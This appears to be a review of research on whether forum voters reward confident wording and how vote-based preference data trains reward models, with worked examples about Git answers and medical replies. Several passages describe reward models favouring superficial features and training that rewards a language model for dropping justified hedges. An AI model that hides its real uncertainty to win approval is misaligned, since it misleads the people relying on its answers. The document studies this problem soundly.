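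Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions, by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. That is 0.22 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The effect on trust was larger, at 0.39 standard deviations. Participants also expected the uncertain versions to be less useful and less interesting to their followers.

This is the best evidence here that tone alone can affect people's reactions, since both versions report the same finding. But the experiment had no plain version for comparison, so it can't show whether the hedges discouraged sharing or the strengtheners encouraged it. Sharing also differs from voting, because a person may share a striking claim to entertain friends, while an upvote on a forum is supposed to mark a useful answer. Stavrova and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a study in which readers of the *New York Times* website were less likely to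 recommend comments with more uncertain language.

The researchers varied how sure the messages sounded but not whether they were true, so the experiment also did not test whether people reward error. In the probiotic example, the uncertain version may well be more accurate, because a single study seldom demonstrates anything unequivocally, but participants had no easy way to check.

### Marking down a hedge can be reasonable

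Voters who prefer definitive answers may be right to rely on the confidence heuristic. If people hedge mainly when they know less, their hedged answers will be wrong more often. Hedged answers were wrong more often among the language models that Sadi and colleagues tested. No known study has compared the error rates of hedged and definitive answers on forums, so for human writers this remains a plausible assumption.

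Suppose a forum has 100 plain answers, of which 80 are right, and 100 hedged answers, of which 60 are right. A voter who can judge only by wording will upvote more right answers by choosing the plain ones. That voter may not dislike hedging, and may even value it for marking the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Penalizing hedged answers would be a bias only if the penalty were larger than the difference in accuracy justified. None of the three studies of votes measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether voters penalize hedges too much, too little or about the right amount.

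However, voters choose between answers from people who may know different amounts, while a writer knows a fixed amount and chooses how to word it. If someone who is 60% sure deletes "I think", the answer is no more likely to be right, but voters will now treat it like the plain answers, of which 80% are right. If every hedging writer gains votes this way, the forum has 200 plain answers with 140 right, and readers can no longer tell which ones to check. Penalising hedges can thus be reasonable for each voter and still reward writers for hiding their doubts. Training on the votes can likewise reward a language model for dropping its hedges without learning anything new.

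Under this argument, voters also have no reason to mark down answers that state a real exception, since stating one is a sign of knowledge. Cautionary and corrective advice had no effect in either direction in the Reddit result. This is weak evidence that voters don't mark such answers down, but the feature also covers many other kinds of advice.

### An experiment that would separate tone from correctness

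No study found so far has varied both the tone of forum answers and their correctness. The experiment would need questions with answers that researchers can verify, and several versions of each answer. For the question of whether `git reset --hard` can delete untracked files, the versions might be:

| | Hedge | Plain statement | Strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "I think it can, but I'm not sure." | "It can." | "It definitely can." |
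| Wrong | "I think it can't, but I'm not sure." | "It can't." | "It definitely can't." |

Each participant would see one randomly chosen version per question and could vote it up, vote it down or not vote. The researchers would hide the writer's name, the existing score and any sign that the answer had been accepted, since these can influence votes. They would also need to make the versions equally long, perhaps by adding neutral words to the plain statements. Including all three tones would let them measure a penalty for hedges and a bonus for strengtheners separately, which the Twitter experiment did not do.

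For hedges and plain statements, a simple model of the results is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{upvote}) = a + bH + cW + dHW$$

where logit means the logarithm of the odds, H is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a plain one, and W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The effect of a hedge is b when the answer is right and b + d when it is wrong. If voters can recognize errors and value honesty about doubt, b + d should be positive, because a hedged mistake does less harm than a flat one. If b and b + d are both negative, hedging costs votes even when the doubt is justified, and a writer who wants votes should always sound sure.

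That pattern could still come from voters who reasonably take a hedge as a sign of ignorance. To test this, the researchers could tell half of the participants whether each answer is right before they vote. Voters who penalize hedges only because hedged answers are more often wrong should stop penalizing them on answers they know to be right. Any remaining penalty could reflect a taste for confidence, although some voters might object that a needless hedge makes readers waste time checking a correct answer.

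Correctly qualified answers need a separate comparison, because adding an exception changes an answer's content. Participants could see an answer that says "never", one that gives the true exception about a file that is in the way, or one that gives an equally long false exception, such as "except when the file is empty". If the true exception got more votes than the false one, voters would be recognizing correct information. If both got equally many votes and more than "never", the appearance of detail would be enough to win votes.

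The effects are likely to be small, so the experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 600 independent votes on each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one on Reddit (54% against 46%). They would also need many questions, since a result from ten messages could depend on a few odd ones.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out randomized experiments on real Reddit posts because manipulating what users write would be unethical, unrealistic or both. A mock forum with recruited participants avoids the ethical problem, but the participants have no broken program to fix. They may therefore check answers less carefully than a real asker would, which could make tone look more important than it is.

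## User studies comparing chatbot and forum answers

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began comparing its answers with ones from Stack Overflow and Reddit. Like vote counts, these comparisons provide evidence about how readers judge answers. In the most detailed comparison, the researchers also checked which answers were correct, which none of the three vote studies did. But the participants were not casting forum votes, and one of the two answers always came from a chatbot with a recognizable style. The results are better evidence that readers miss errors in fluent answers than that confident wording causes them to miss those errors.

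### ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions

*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed comparison. The researchers selected 517 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers, split almost evenly between conceptual questions, how-to questions and debugging requests. They also balanced popular questions with obscure ones, and older questions with ones posted after ChatGPT's release. They entered each question's title, text and tags into the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and kept its first reply.

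To judge correctness, two researchers compared ChatGPT's answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted answers and with documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They refined their criteria on trial batches until they agreed closely. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.45 to 0.83. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so most answers had only one judge. The work took about 216 hours.

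The researchers classed 52% of ChatGPT's answers as incorrect and 77% as verbose, though 65% covered every part of the question and its solution. More than half of the incorrect answers had conceptual errors, which usually meant that ChatGPT had answered a different question. For example, one person asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++ and got an explanation of why hiding data is useful. About a third had factual errors, such as invented features of a software library, and 28% had faulty code. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer usually flags at once, while 48% were logic errors, which may let the code run without an error message.

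Kabir and colleagues used the accepted answers as a benchmark and did not grade them in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 52%. Accepted answers can be wrong too, as Fischer and colleagues found for security code. Kabir and colleagues also counted terminology errors, such as a block of Python code labelled "perl", so some of the "incorrect" answers may still have solved the asker's problem.

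ChatGPT did worse on obscure and recent questions. It was wrong on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed, and on 47% of the questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted after. A well-calibrated writer would have hedged more on the obscure and recent ones. The study can't show whether ChatGPT did, because the researchers analysed the wording of its answers to a separate sample of 2,000 questions and did not grade those answers.

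### Fewer hedges but no more strengtheners

For the 2,000 questions, Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's wording with that of human answers using LIWC, the word-counting program that Goyal and colleagues applied to Reddit. Some of the differences were large:

| Kind of wording | ChatGPT's answers relative to human answers |
|---|---|
| Analytical style | +21% |
| "Clout" (confident, influential language) | +13% |
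| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | −10% |
| Words of certainty, such as "always" | −4% (not significant) |
| Negative emotion | −34% |
| Informal language | −54% |

ChatGPT therefore sounded more confident by LIWC's overall score without using more words of certainty. The researchers noticed phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", but not often enough to raise its count of such words above the human one. The difference came more from what ChatGPT left out. Human writers more often added "I guess" and warned readers about the risks of a solution. Zhou and colleagues found that readers take plain statements as confident, so an answer can sound sure simply because it has no hedges.

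Automatic measures of tone are unreliable, however. Kabir and colleagues also used a sentiment-labelling program, which rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human ones as positive. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, used a different program, which rated 97% of the same model's answers and 96% of Stack Overflow answers as neutral. The two studies used different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

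### Twelve programmers choose between answers

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 people (seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer) to compare answers to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the questions wrongly and three correctly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human one unlabeled, in random order and in the same visual format. They rated both answers, chose the one they preferred, guessed which was machine-written and said which one, if either, was wrong. They could search the web and read documentation, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions in the 20 minutes allowed, which produced 56 pairs of ratings in total.

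Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They rated the human answers more correct (4.4 against 3.2 out of 5), more concise and more useful, and about equally comprehensive. But they failed to identify the wrong answer 39% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would have failed about two thirds of the time, so the participants did detect many errors.

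When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions (63%), so most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong even if they had chosen without regard to correctness. The exact baseline depends on which questions participants reached, since everyone saw them in the same order and few had time for all eight.

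In interviews, 10 of the 12 participants said that correctness was the main reason for their preferences. Eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and completeness, and six mentioned how insightful or informative the answer was. Six mentioned language style, of whom four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two liked the casual style of the human answers. Five mentioned formatting.

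The researchers also asked participants who had missed an error why they had missed it. Seven said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relationship between self-rated expertise and missed errors. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Two of the 12 participants marked an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it. The researchers attributed some of the mistakes to logic "presented with positive assertions", but they did not count confidence among the reasons given in the interviews.

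Even if all 56 ratings were independent, the 35% and the 39% would each have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and ratings by the same person are not independent. The 39% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often training would reward an error.

The abstract of an early version of the paper wrongly stated that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39.34% of the time. In that version's results section, the preference is 34.82%, and 39.34% is the share of errors that participants missed. The version for CHI 2024, a conference on human-computer interaction, gives 35% for preference and 39% for missed errors, but by then other papers had repeated the wrong figure. The later version also adds a small test of GPT-4 and a longer list of limitations, including that the researchers asked ChatGPT each question only once and never asked a follow-up, as a real user might.

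### What developers complained about on Reddit

*Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (Li, Mynatt and colleagues, 2023) is one of the papers that repeat the 39.34% figure. The study covers 1,758 Reddit posts that developers wrote of their own accord about using ChatGPT for programming or comparing it with Stack Overflow. The posts date from the five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers developed their list of themes from the 100 posts with the most comments and upvotes, whose comments they also read, and another 100 chosen at random.

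Users liked ChatGPT's speed and patience, and many contrasted these with the hostility they had met on Stack Overflow. Their most prominent complaint was that ChatGPT was unreliable. It invented libraries, commands and citations, and users remarked on the "calm and assured confidence" of its wrong answers. They also missed the votes and critical comments that help them check an answer on Stack Overflow. One user wrote that ChatGPT helps only those who can judge its answers for themselves, whereas on Stack Overflow you know that an answer with 50 upvotes is correct.

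Forum votes deserve less trust than users give them, at least for security code. But votes and comments give forum readers a second opinion. Chatbot users had none, which may have made the confident tone bother them more. Li and colleagues suggest that developers post doubtful chatbot answers on a forum so that people can vote on them. However, for errors that a quick test would miss, voters would be judging the same confident prose as the chatbot's user.

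The complaints come from people who had already found out that an answer was wrong. Anyone who still believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain, so the posts provide little evidence of whether people dislike confident answers before they discover a mistake. The complaints fit Sah, Moore and MacCoun's finding that confident advisers lose credibility when people can see their mistakes. Li and colleagues did not report how many posts made each complaint. Almost 40% of the posts came from a single community devoted to ChatGPT, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

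### Doctors and chatbots on r/AskDocs

Programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues usually preferred the human answer, but the best-known comparison in medicine had the opposite result. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit community where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. A doctor had answered each one in October 2022, and the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT that December.

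Three health professionals from a team of five compared each pair of replies. The replies were in random order, and the researchers had removed identifying phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies as good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' replies. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' replies.

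One reason for caution is that the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so the evaluators were often comparing a full explanation with a quick note from an unpaid volunteer. "Quality" was also the evaluators' overall impression, and nobody checked the replies against an independent standard of correctness. The evaluators were not patients, and all five had co-written the paper, so they knew what it was testing.

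Participants in these studies may also have recognized the chatbot's answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators recognized 69, 70 and 70 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, respectively. Programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study identified the machine's answer 81% of the time. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) also found that users could easily tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones. It judged ChatGPT's answers to be similar in meaning but lower in quality.

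Evaluators in the study by Ayers and colleagues would not necessarily have rated the chatbot's replies higher if they recognized them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies as better, more empathetic and more trustworthy. But participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a doctor had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a doctor. If Ayers and colleagues' evaluators shared this bias, recognizing the chatbot's replies would have lowered their ratings.

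The medical replies are relevant to confidence because evaluators often preferred the more cautious one. In one of the published examples, a man had found a hard lump and was worried about cancer. The doctor told him it was not an emergency and that he should book an appointment. ChatGPT listed possible causes, said that an accurate diagnosis would need a physical examination, and described when he should go to a clinic sooner. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply and gave it the maximum score for quality. A handful of examples can't establish a pattern, but researchers found something similar in the replication, where they coded the chatbot's replies as more collaborative and less directive than the doctors'.

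Another example shows that people can prefer an answer they consider less informative. Someone had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply, although on average they rated the quality of the doctor's slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33). The doctor's reply listed the warning signs and little else, and it scored 2.33 for empathy, against 4.67 for ChatGPT's.

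### How accuracy has changed since 2023

The error rates from these early studies are now mainly of historical interest. Kabir and colleagues reported an early sign of improvement in the later version of their paper. GPT-4 correctly answered six of 21 questions randomly sampled from those GPT-3.5 had got wrong. If the same proportion held for all of GPT-3.5's errors, and GPT-4 made no new ones, the error rate would fall from 52% to about 37%. This estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and it is probably too optimistic because GPT-4 would have got wrong some questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

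In a 2025 paper, Da Silva and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA-2, both from 2023 or earlier, on a larger set of 768 questions. Half the questions were from before ChatGPT's release and half were from after it. The researchers measured reliability as the similarity between a model's answer and the accepted one, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.642 and LLaMA-2 averaged 0.617, a statistically significant but small difference. Questions about software frameworks and libraries made up the largest share of low scores for both models.

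Two of the paper's examples show that these scores are not accuracy rates. One asker wanted a list of the keys without values in a Java table. LLaMA-2's code returned the empty values instead, but its answer scored 0.89 because the text was so close to the accepted answer. Another asker wanted to export a fillable PDF form from a program that can't do this. ChatGPT correctly said it was impossible and suggested alternatives, but the extra material lowered its score to 0.10.

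The researchers also had the models themselves rate how closely the answers matched in meaning. LLaMA-2 rated only 7.4% of the pairs as having low similarity and ChatGPT 22.1%, while the lead researcher, checking a sample by hand, found low similarity in about 44%. The two models' ratings barely agreed. Models of that generation were thus poor substitutes for a human check, and they overrated similarity.

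Models have become much better at programming since then, so the 52% is not a reliable estimate of a current chatbot's error rate. No known study has repeated the 517-question test on a 2026 model. The nearest recent equivalent is a medical study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026). It used 50 questions posted on r/AskDocs in 2025, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions, and four doctors rated all 150 replies.

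The doctors gave separate ratings for accuracy, completeness, clear communication, empathy and whether a reply "Recognizes Uncertainty", among other qualities. This improves on asking only which reply is better, since an accurate reply can still sound too sure. The researchers used the same scheme for three other tasks, including making health-related images and drafting letters between doctors. Accuracy and recognizing uncertainty were two of five weaknesses that recurred across the four tasks.

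Even experts find such qualities hard to rate consistently. Pairs of raters chose the same point on the four-point scale only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task, and agreed 59% to 80% of the time on whether a rating should be positive or negative. The study included only the top physician reply to each question, with no less popular reply for comparison, so it can't show what voters reward.

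How much harm a confident tone does depends on the model's accuracy. If a model states everything plainly and is right 48% of the time, like ChatGPT in 2023, a reader who takes each answer as certain will be misled about half the time. If it is right 95% of the time, that reader will be misled once in 20 answers. But a reader who has seen 19 good answers may not check the twentieth, and its wording gives them no reason to.

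### Why preferring a chatbot differs from preferring confidence

A chatbot's answer differs from a forum answer in many ways at once. In the medical comparison, it was four times as long, and it was also warmer, more complete and better organized. Any of these differences could have led the evaluators to prefer it. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with ChatGPT and Gemini on other features that could influence a reader, including reading level and the use of medical disclaimers.

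None of these features seems to decide the outcome on its own. ChatGPT's answers to the questions about medicines were also much longer than the doctors' (a median of 186 words against 77), but the doctors did better. On Stack Overflow questions, ChatGPT's answers were only about 25% longer than the human answers on average, and programmers usually preferred the human answers. Those were accepted answers, which someone had already found useful, while Ayers and colleagues used a doctor's first reply whether or not it had helped anyone.

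Among the programmers, ChatGPT's answers lost about two thirds of the time even though they generally had fewer hedges, most likely because the participants could see that many of them were wrong. The evaluators in the study of doctors' answers do not seem to have rewarded certainty either, since some of the winning replies were quite cautious. But both groups could still have a modest preference for confidence, hidden by larger differences in correctness, length or warmth. The 8-point effect that Movva and colleagues found among Reddit voters would be easy to miss in 56 ratings.

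Researchers could count the hedges in the 390 existing medical replies and test whether the chatbot's advantage was larger where it hedged less than the doctor, after adjusting for length and empathy. But a doctor who hedges may be facing a harder case, so the replies would still differ in content. Isolating the effect of confidence would require an experiment that presents the same answer in different tones, like the mock forum with its right and wrong versions.

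Forum voters may also catch fewer errors than Kabir and colleagues' participants did. Those participants knew an answer might be wrong, had a second answer to compare it with and spent about four minutes on each question. A voter can upvote after a few seconds, and nobody asks them to look for mistakes. But voters choose which questions to read, so they may know the subject better than a student given eight questions in a fixed order.

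## How votes become preference pairs and a reward score

The worst answer to a popular question can have more upvotes than the best answer to an obscure one, so developers who train models on votes usually compare answers to the same question and record only which one did better. Their rules for deciding which did better differ in how they count votes and whether they account for posting time.

### Rules for building pairs

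Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe an exact rule that they used at the AI company Anthropic. For a Stack Exchange answer with a vote score v of zero or more, they calculated

$$s = \text{round}\bigl(\log_2(1+v)\bigr) + a$$

where a is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote score got −1. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different values of s and labelled the higher one as better. They skipped questions where this was impossible, and ended up with 5.8 million training pairs.

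The logarithm and rounding group vote counts into bands that get wider: 0, 1, 2 to 4, 5 to 10, 11 to 21, and so on. An answer with 5 votes ties with one that has 10 but scores higher than one that has 4. Acceptance moves an answer up one band, roughly the same effect as doubling its votes.

Askell and colleagues also built 1.1 million pairs from Reddit by taking two comments at the same point in a discussion and preferring the one with more upvotes. They trained first on all these pairs, then on smaller sets of human judgments. In the first stage, it worked better to split each pair into two separate labels, "good" for the winner and "bad" for the loser, although this meant that a good answer was labeled "bad" if the other comment had more upvotes.

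Neither of these rules adjusts for the extra time that early comments have to collect votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues dealt with this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) by keeping a pair only if the preferred comment has the higher score and is not the older of the two, so its lead can't come from a head start. They also required a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment. The dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A later version, SHP-2, extends the same reasoning to Stack Exchange (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, *LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026).

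Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers a simpler collection called *StackExchange Paired*. It contains more than 10 million pairs in which one answer was rated better than the other, with at most 10 pairs per question. The company's guide to training a reward model on Stack Exchange data, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, uses 100,000 pairs for training and another 50,000 for testing.

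### The three Git answers as training data

Suppose the three replies about whether `git reset --hard` deletes untracked files had the following history. The times and votes are invented.

| Answer | Time of posting | Vote score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it never does." | 9:00 | 10 | Yes |
| "I think not, but I'm not sure." | 9:05 | 2 | No |
| "Usually not, except when an untracked file is in the way..." | 9:30 | 7 | No |

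The correct answer came last because it took longest to write. The rules turn this history into different training data:

| Rule | Possible pairs (winner first) | Result for the correctly qualified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher vote score wins | never > except; never > not sure; except > not sure | One loss, one win |
| Askell and colleagues | The same three, of which they would sample one | A loss if they sample "never > except" |
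| SHP | except > not sure | One win |

Under the formula that Askell and colleagues used, the qualified answer loses only because the asker accepted the other one. Vote scores of 10 and 7 both round to 3, so without acceptance the two answers would tie and could not form a pair. Acceptance adds one point, which makes the scores 4 and 3. The asker may have run the command in a folder where no untracked file was in the way.

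The SHP rule removes the loss because "No, it never does" was posted first and may have won through exposure. But if that answer had appeared at 10:00 and still received 10 votes, SHP would keep all three pairs, including the one in which the false answer beats the correct one. The rule can also remove good evidence. If the qualified answer had come first and won the most votes, SHP would drop both of its wins, because the earlier answer in a pair can never be the preferred one.

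Adjusting for time therefore corrects for one advantage unrelated to quality, but the Stanford researchers warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. They also note that people can see a comment's score before they vote, and that a high score attracts more upvotes. A newer comment that gets a few early upvotes by luck could therefore overtake an older one.

### How a reward model learns from a pair

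The reward model reads a question and an answer and produces a single number, r. To connect these numbers to the labels, developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has a 73% probability. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every answer's score would not change these probabilities. A reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

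Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, called the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{preferred}}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a partly trained model scores the qualified Git answer at 1 and "No, it never does" at 0, but the label marks "never" as the voters' preference. The loss is 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the label had marked the qualified answer. The correction is also stronger, because it is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the preference opposite to the label (73% rather than 27%). Training then raises the score of the false answer and lowers the score of the correct one, and the scores of answers similar to each move in the same direction.

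A reward model can become very good at this task without learning which answers are true. Askell and colleagues tested their models on pairs of summaries that people had ranked, and found that all but the smallest were very well calibrated about people's preferences. A model that correctly predicts that 80% of voters will choose the false answer "No, it never does" is well calibrated about their preferences, but it gives that false answer the higher reward.

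### Any feature that predicts votes can earn reward

The loss depends on which answer won, not why. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer is definitive. If definitive answers win 54% of pairs, as the 8-point advantage on Reddit implies, the average loss is lowest when the model adds ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16, to their score.

The reward model would give confident wording the same bonus whether voters like a confident tone or they only want correct answers and confident writers happen to know more. Even if wording influenced no votes, the model would reward it because it is the only sign of the writer's knowledge that the model can detect.

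Real reward models take the whole text as input. If a model can detect directly that an answer is correct, it relies less on tone as a clue, and the bonus for tone should shrink to the part of tone's effect on votes that correctness doesn't explain. How far it shrinks depends on how much the model has learned about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about how Git handles untracked files can score an answer about them only by how it sounds, as would a voter without that knowledge.

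Several researchers have found reward models relying on clues of this kind. *StackLlama*, Hugging Face's account of training a chatbot on Stack Exchange votes, reports that the reward model had learned that answers with blocks of code usually rank high. Such answers do usually rank high on the forum, but adding an empty code block doesn't make an answer better. Askell and colleagues suspected that training on preference pairs alone leads a model to pick up "trivial" features, such as text length or how often certain tokens occur. They got better results in the second stage when they also trained the model to predict the text of the winning answers.

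A reward model can score answers poorly when its training pairs leave out the relevant comparisons. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored well-supported answers written by a language model below irrelevant answers to related questions. A likely reason is that both answers in a forum pair respond to the same question and are usually on topic, so the model gets little training in detecting irrelevant answers. The researchers corrected such problems by adding pairs built on other principles. A reward model that seldom sees a correct hedged answer paired with a false definitive one likewise gets little training in telling them apart.

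Jahan and colleagues give a rough idea of which qualities predict the preferred answer. They scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores, which amounts to a very small Bradley-Terry model. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, and the rest from people's ratings of answers. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), while factuality had a weight of only 0.05.

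Voters may still care about facts. An automatic tool scored factuality, and errors in such scores push a weight towards zero. Voters also can't use factuality to choose between two accurate answers. The nine qualities did not include confidence, so the study can't show how much tone mattered. But its model picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, and much larger language models judging the same pairs did so 68% to 69% of the time. Predicting votes moderately well evidently doesn't require much fact-checking.

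### What the labels leave out

The reward model doesn't receive the reasons for votes. One person may have upvoted "No, it never does" because the command worked for them, another because the answer was short, and a third to thank the writer, but the label combines their votes. Askell and colleagues gave the model only the Stack Exchange question and answer, without the discussion below, so a comment from somebody who lost a file could affect the label only by influencing later votes.

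The size of the margin disappears too. In the Git example, a win by 10 votes to 7 counts the same as a win by 10 to 2. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, propose keeping some of this information. Where the usual method treats the winner as preferred with certainty, they estimate the probability that people prefer it from the votes for each answer, v₁ and v₂:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

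The constant c works like adding c imaginary votes to each side, which keeps a handful of real votes from producing an extreme estimate. Cho and colleagues illustrate the formula, with c set to 1, using an SHP discussion about reducing the sugar in recipes, where the comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. Ordinary training would treat the preference for 101 over 9 and the preference for 15 over 14 as equally certain, but the formula gives estimates of 0.91 for the first and only 0.52 for the second.

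For the Git answers, the estimated probability that people prefer "never" to the correctly qualified answer is 11/19, or 0.58, and the estimated probability that they prefer the qualified answer to the hedged one is 8/11, or 0.73. When these estimates replace the usual label, the loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two possible labels. For a single pair, it is lowest when the scores differ by ln((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)), which would give the false answer a lead of 0.32 over the correct one. With the usual label, a larger lead always reduces the loss.

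Cho and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on SHP. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 42.1% of the time with ordinary DPO and 51.8% with vote weighting. With a smaller model, Pythia, the figures were 52.9% and 53.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

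Vote weighting can help most when voters disagree. But the formula treats each vote as an independent choice between the two answers, while forum readers can upvote both, and the scores already displayed influence their votes. If a hundred people followed one another's votes, the formula would count those votes as strong evidence. And if most voters prefer confident wording, more votes will only strengthen the apparent evidence that the confident answer is better.

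It is less clear whether the margin matters in practice. The Stanford researchers found that training only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score made their model more accurate on many test pairs, even though it had less data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) grouped Stack Exchange pairs by vote margin and concluded that the margin made no real difference, though their results are somewhat mixed. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart scored 80% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, against 84% to 86% for wider margins, but they did best on another test, RM-Bench. The two studies also had different aims, since the Stanford researchers were predicting Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues were testing how well the training carried over to other tasks.

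People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so the preference pairs contain few examples of "I don't know" winning or losing. A chatbot, however, has to reply to every question it gets. Questions that few people can answer are probably underrepresented too. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have just one reply, and a pair requires two. If many of those posts ask harder or more obscure questions, the training data has the fewest examples of the questions where admitting doubt would most often be right.

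### WorldPM and the effect of scale

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, carried out the largest published study of reward models trained on forum votes. They tested whether such models keep improving as they get bigger and are trained on more data, as language models do at predicting text.

The researchers first compared three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange pairs scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, another question-and-answer site. They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, counting an answer's acceptance as one extra upvote and making no adjustment for time. They used these pairs to train models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and no model was trained on the same pair twice.

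A model trained only on the mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. Voters' habits on one subject may therefore affect how a reward model scores answers on another. For example, if mathematics voters prefer answers that sound certain, the model may also favor certainty in medical answers, where it is less appropriate. However, the Stanford researchers' much smaller models predicted votes poorly in communities unrelated to the ones they were trained on. The size of the models, the forums or the tests may explain the difference.

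Wang and colleagues used three kinds of test, and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on each:

| Kind of test | What the model had to do | Effect of more data and larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject answers with planted factual errors, or well-written ones that were off topic or incomplete | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding, science and similar tasks | The smallest model did not improve on any test, the middle one improved slightly on two, and the largest improved throughout |
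| Subjective | Match the preferences of chatbot users, trained raters or GPT-4 | No improvement with more data, and sometimes a decline |

The first two results indicate that votes contain information about correctness. This counts against the simplest worry about votes, that voters reward only a good impression. If they did, more votes should not make a model better at rejecting polished answers with errors in them. A large enough model can extract that information, even though a reader looking at a single score often can't.

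One example in the paper concerns the false claim that, for whole numbers, a + c divides b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. A chatbot user had preferred an answer that opens with "This statement is true" and gives a faulty proof over one that disproves the claim with a counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). The largest models had enough mathematical knowledge to apply what they had learned from votes to this example. WorldPM scored the confident false answer at −1.84 and the correct one at 0.76, which implies a 93% preference for the correct one. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often the model scores a correct answer above a confident false one.

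The subjective results may have more to do with style. Wang and colleagues measured style by an answer's length and its use of lists, headings and bold text. Early in training, the model picked the right answer in 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer one, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. It had quickly learned that longer answers usually win. With more data, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first group but gradually rose on the second, so it was learning to recognize the exceptions.

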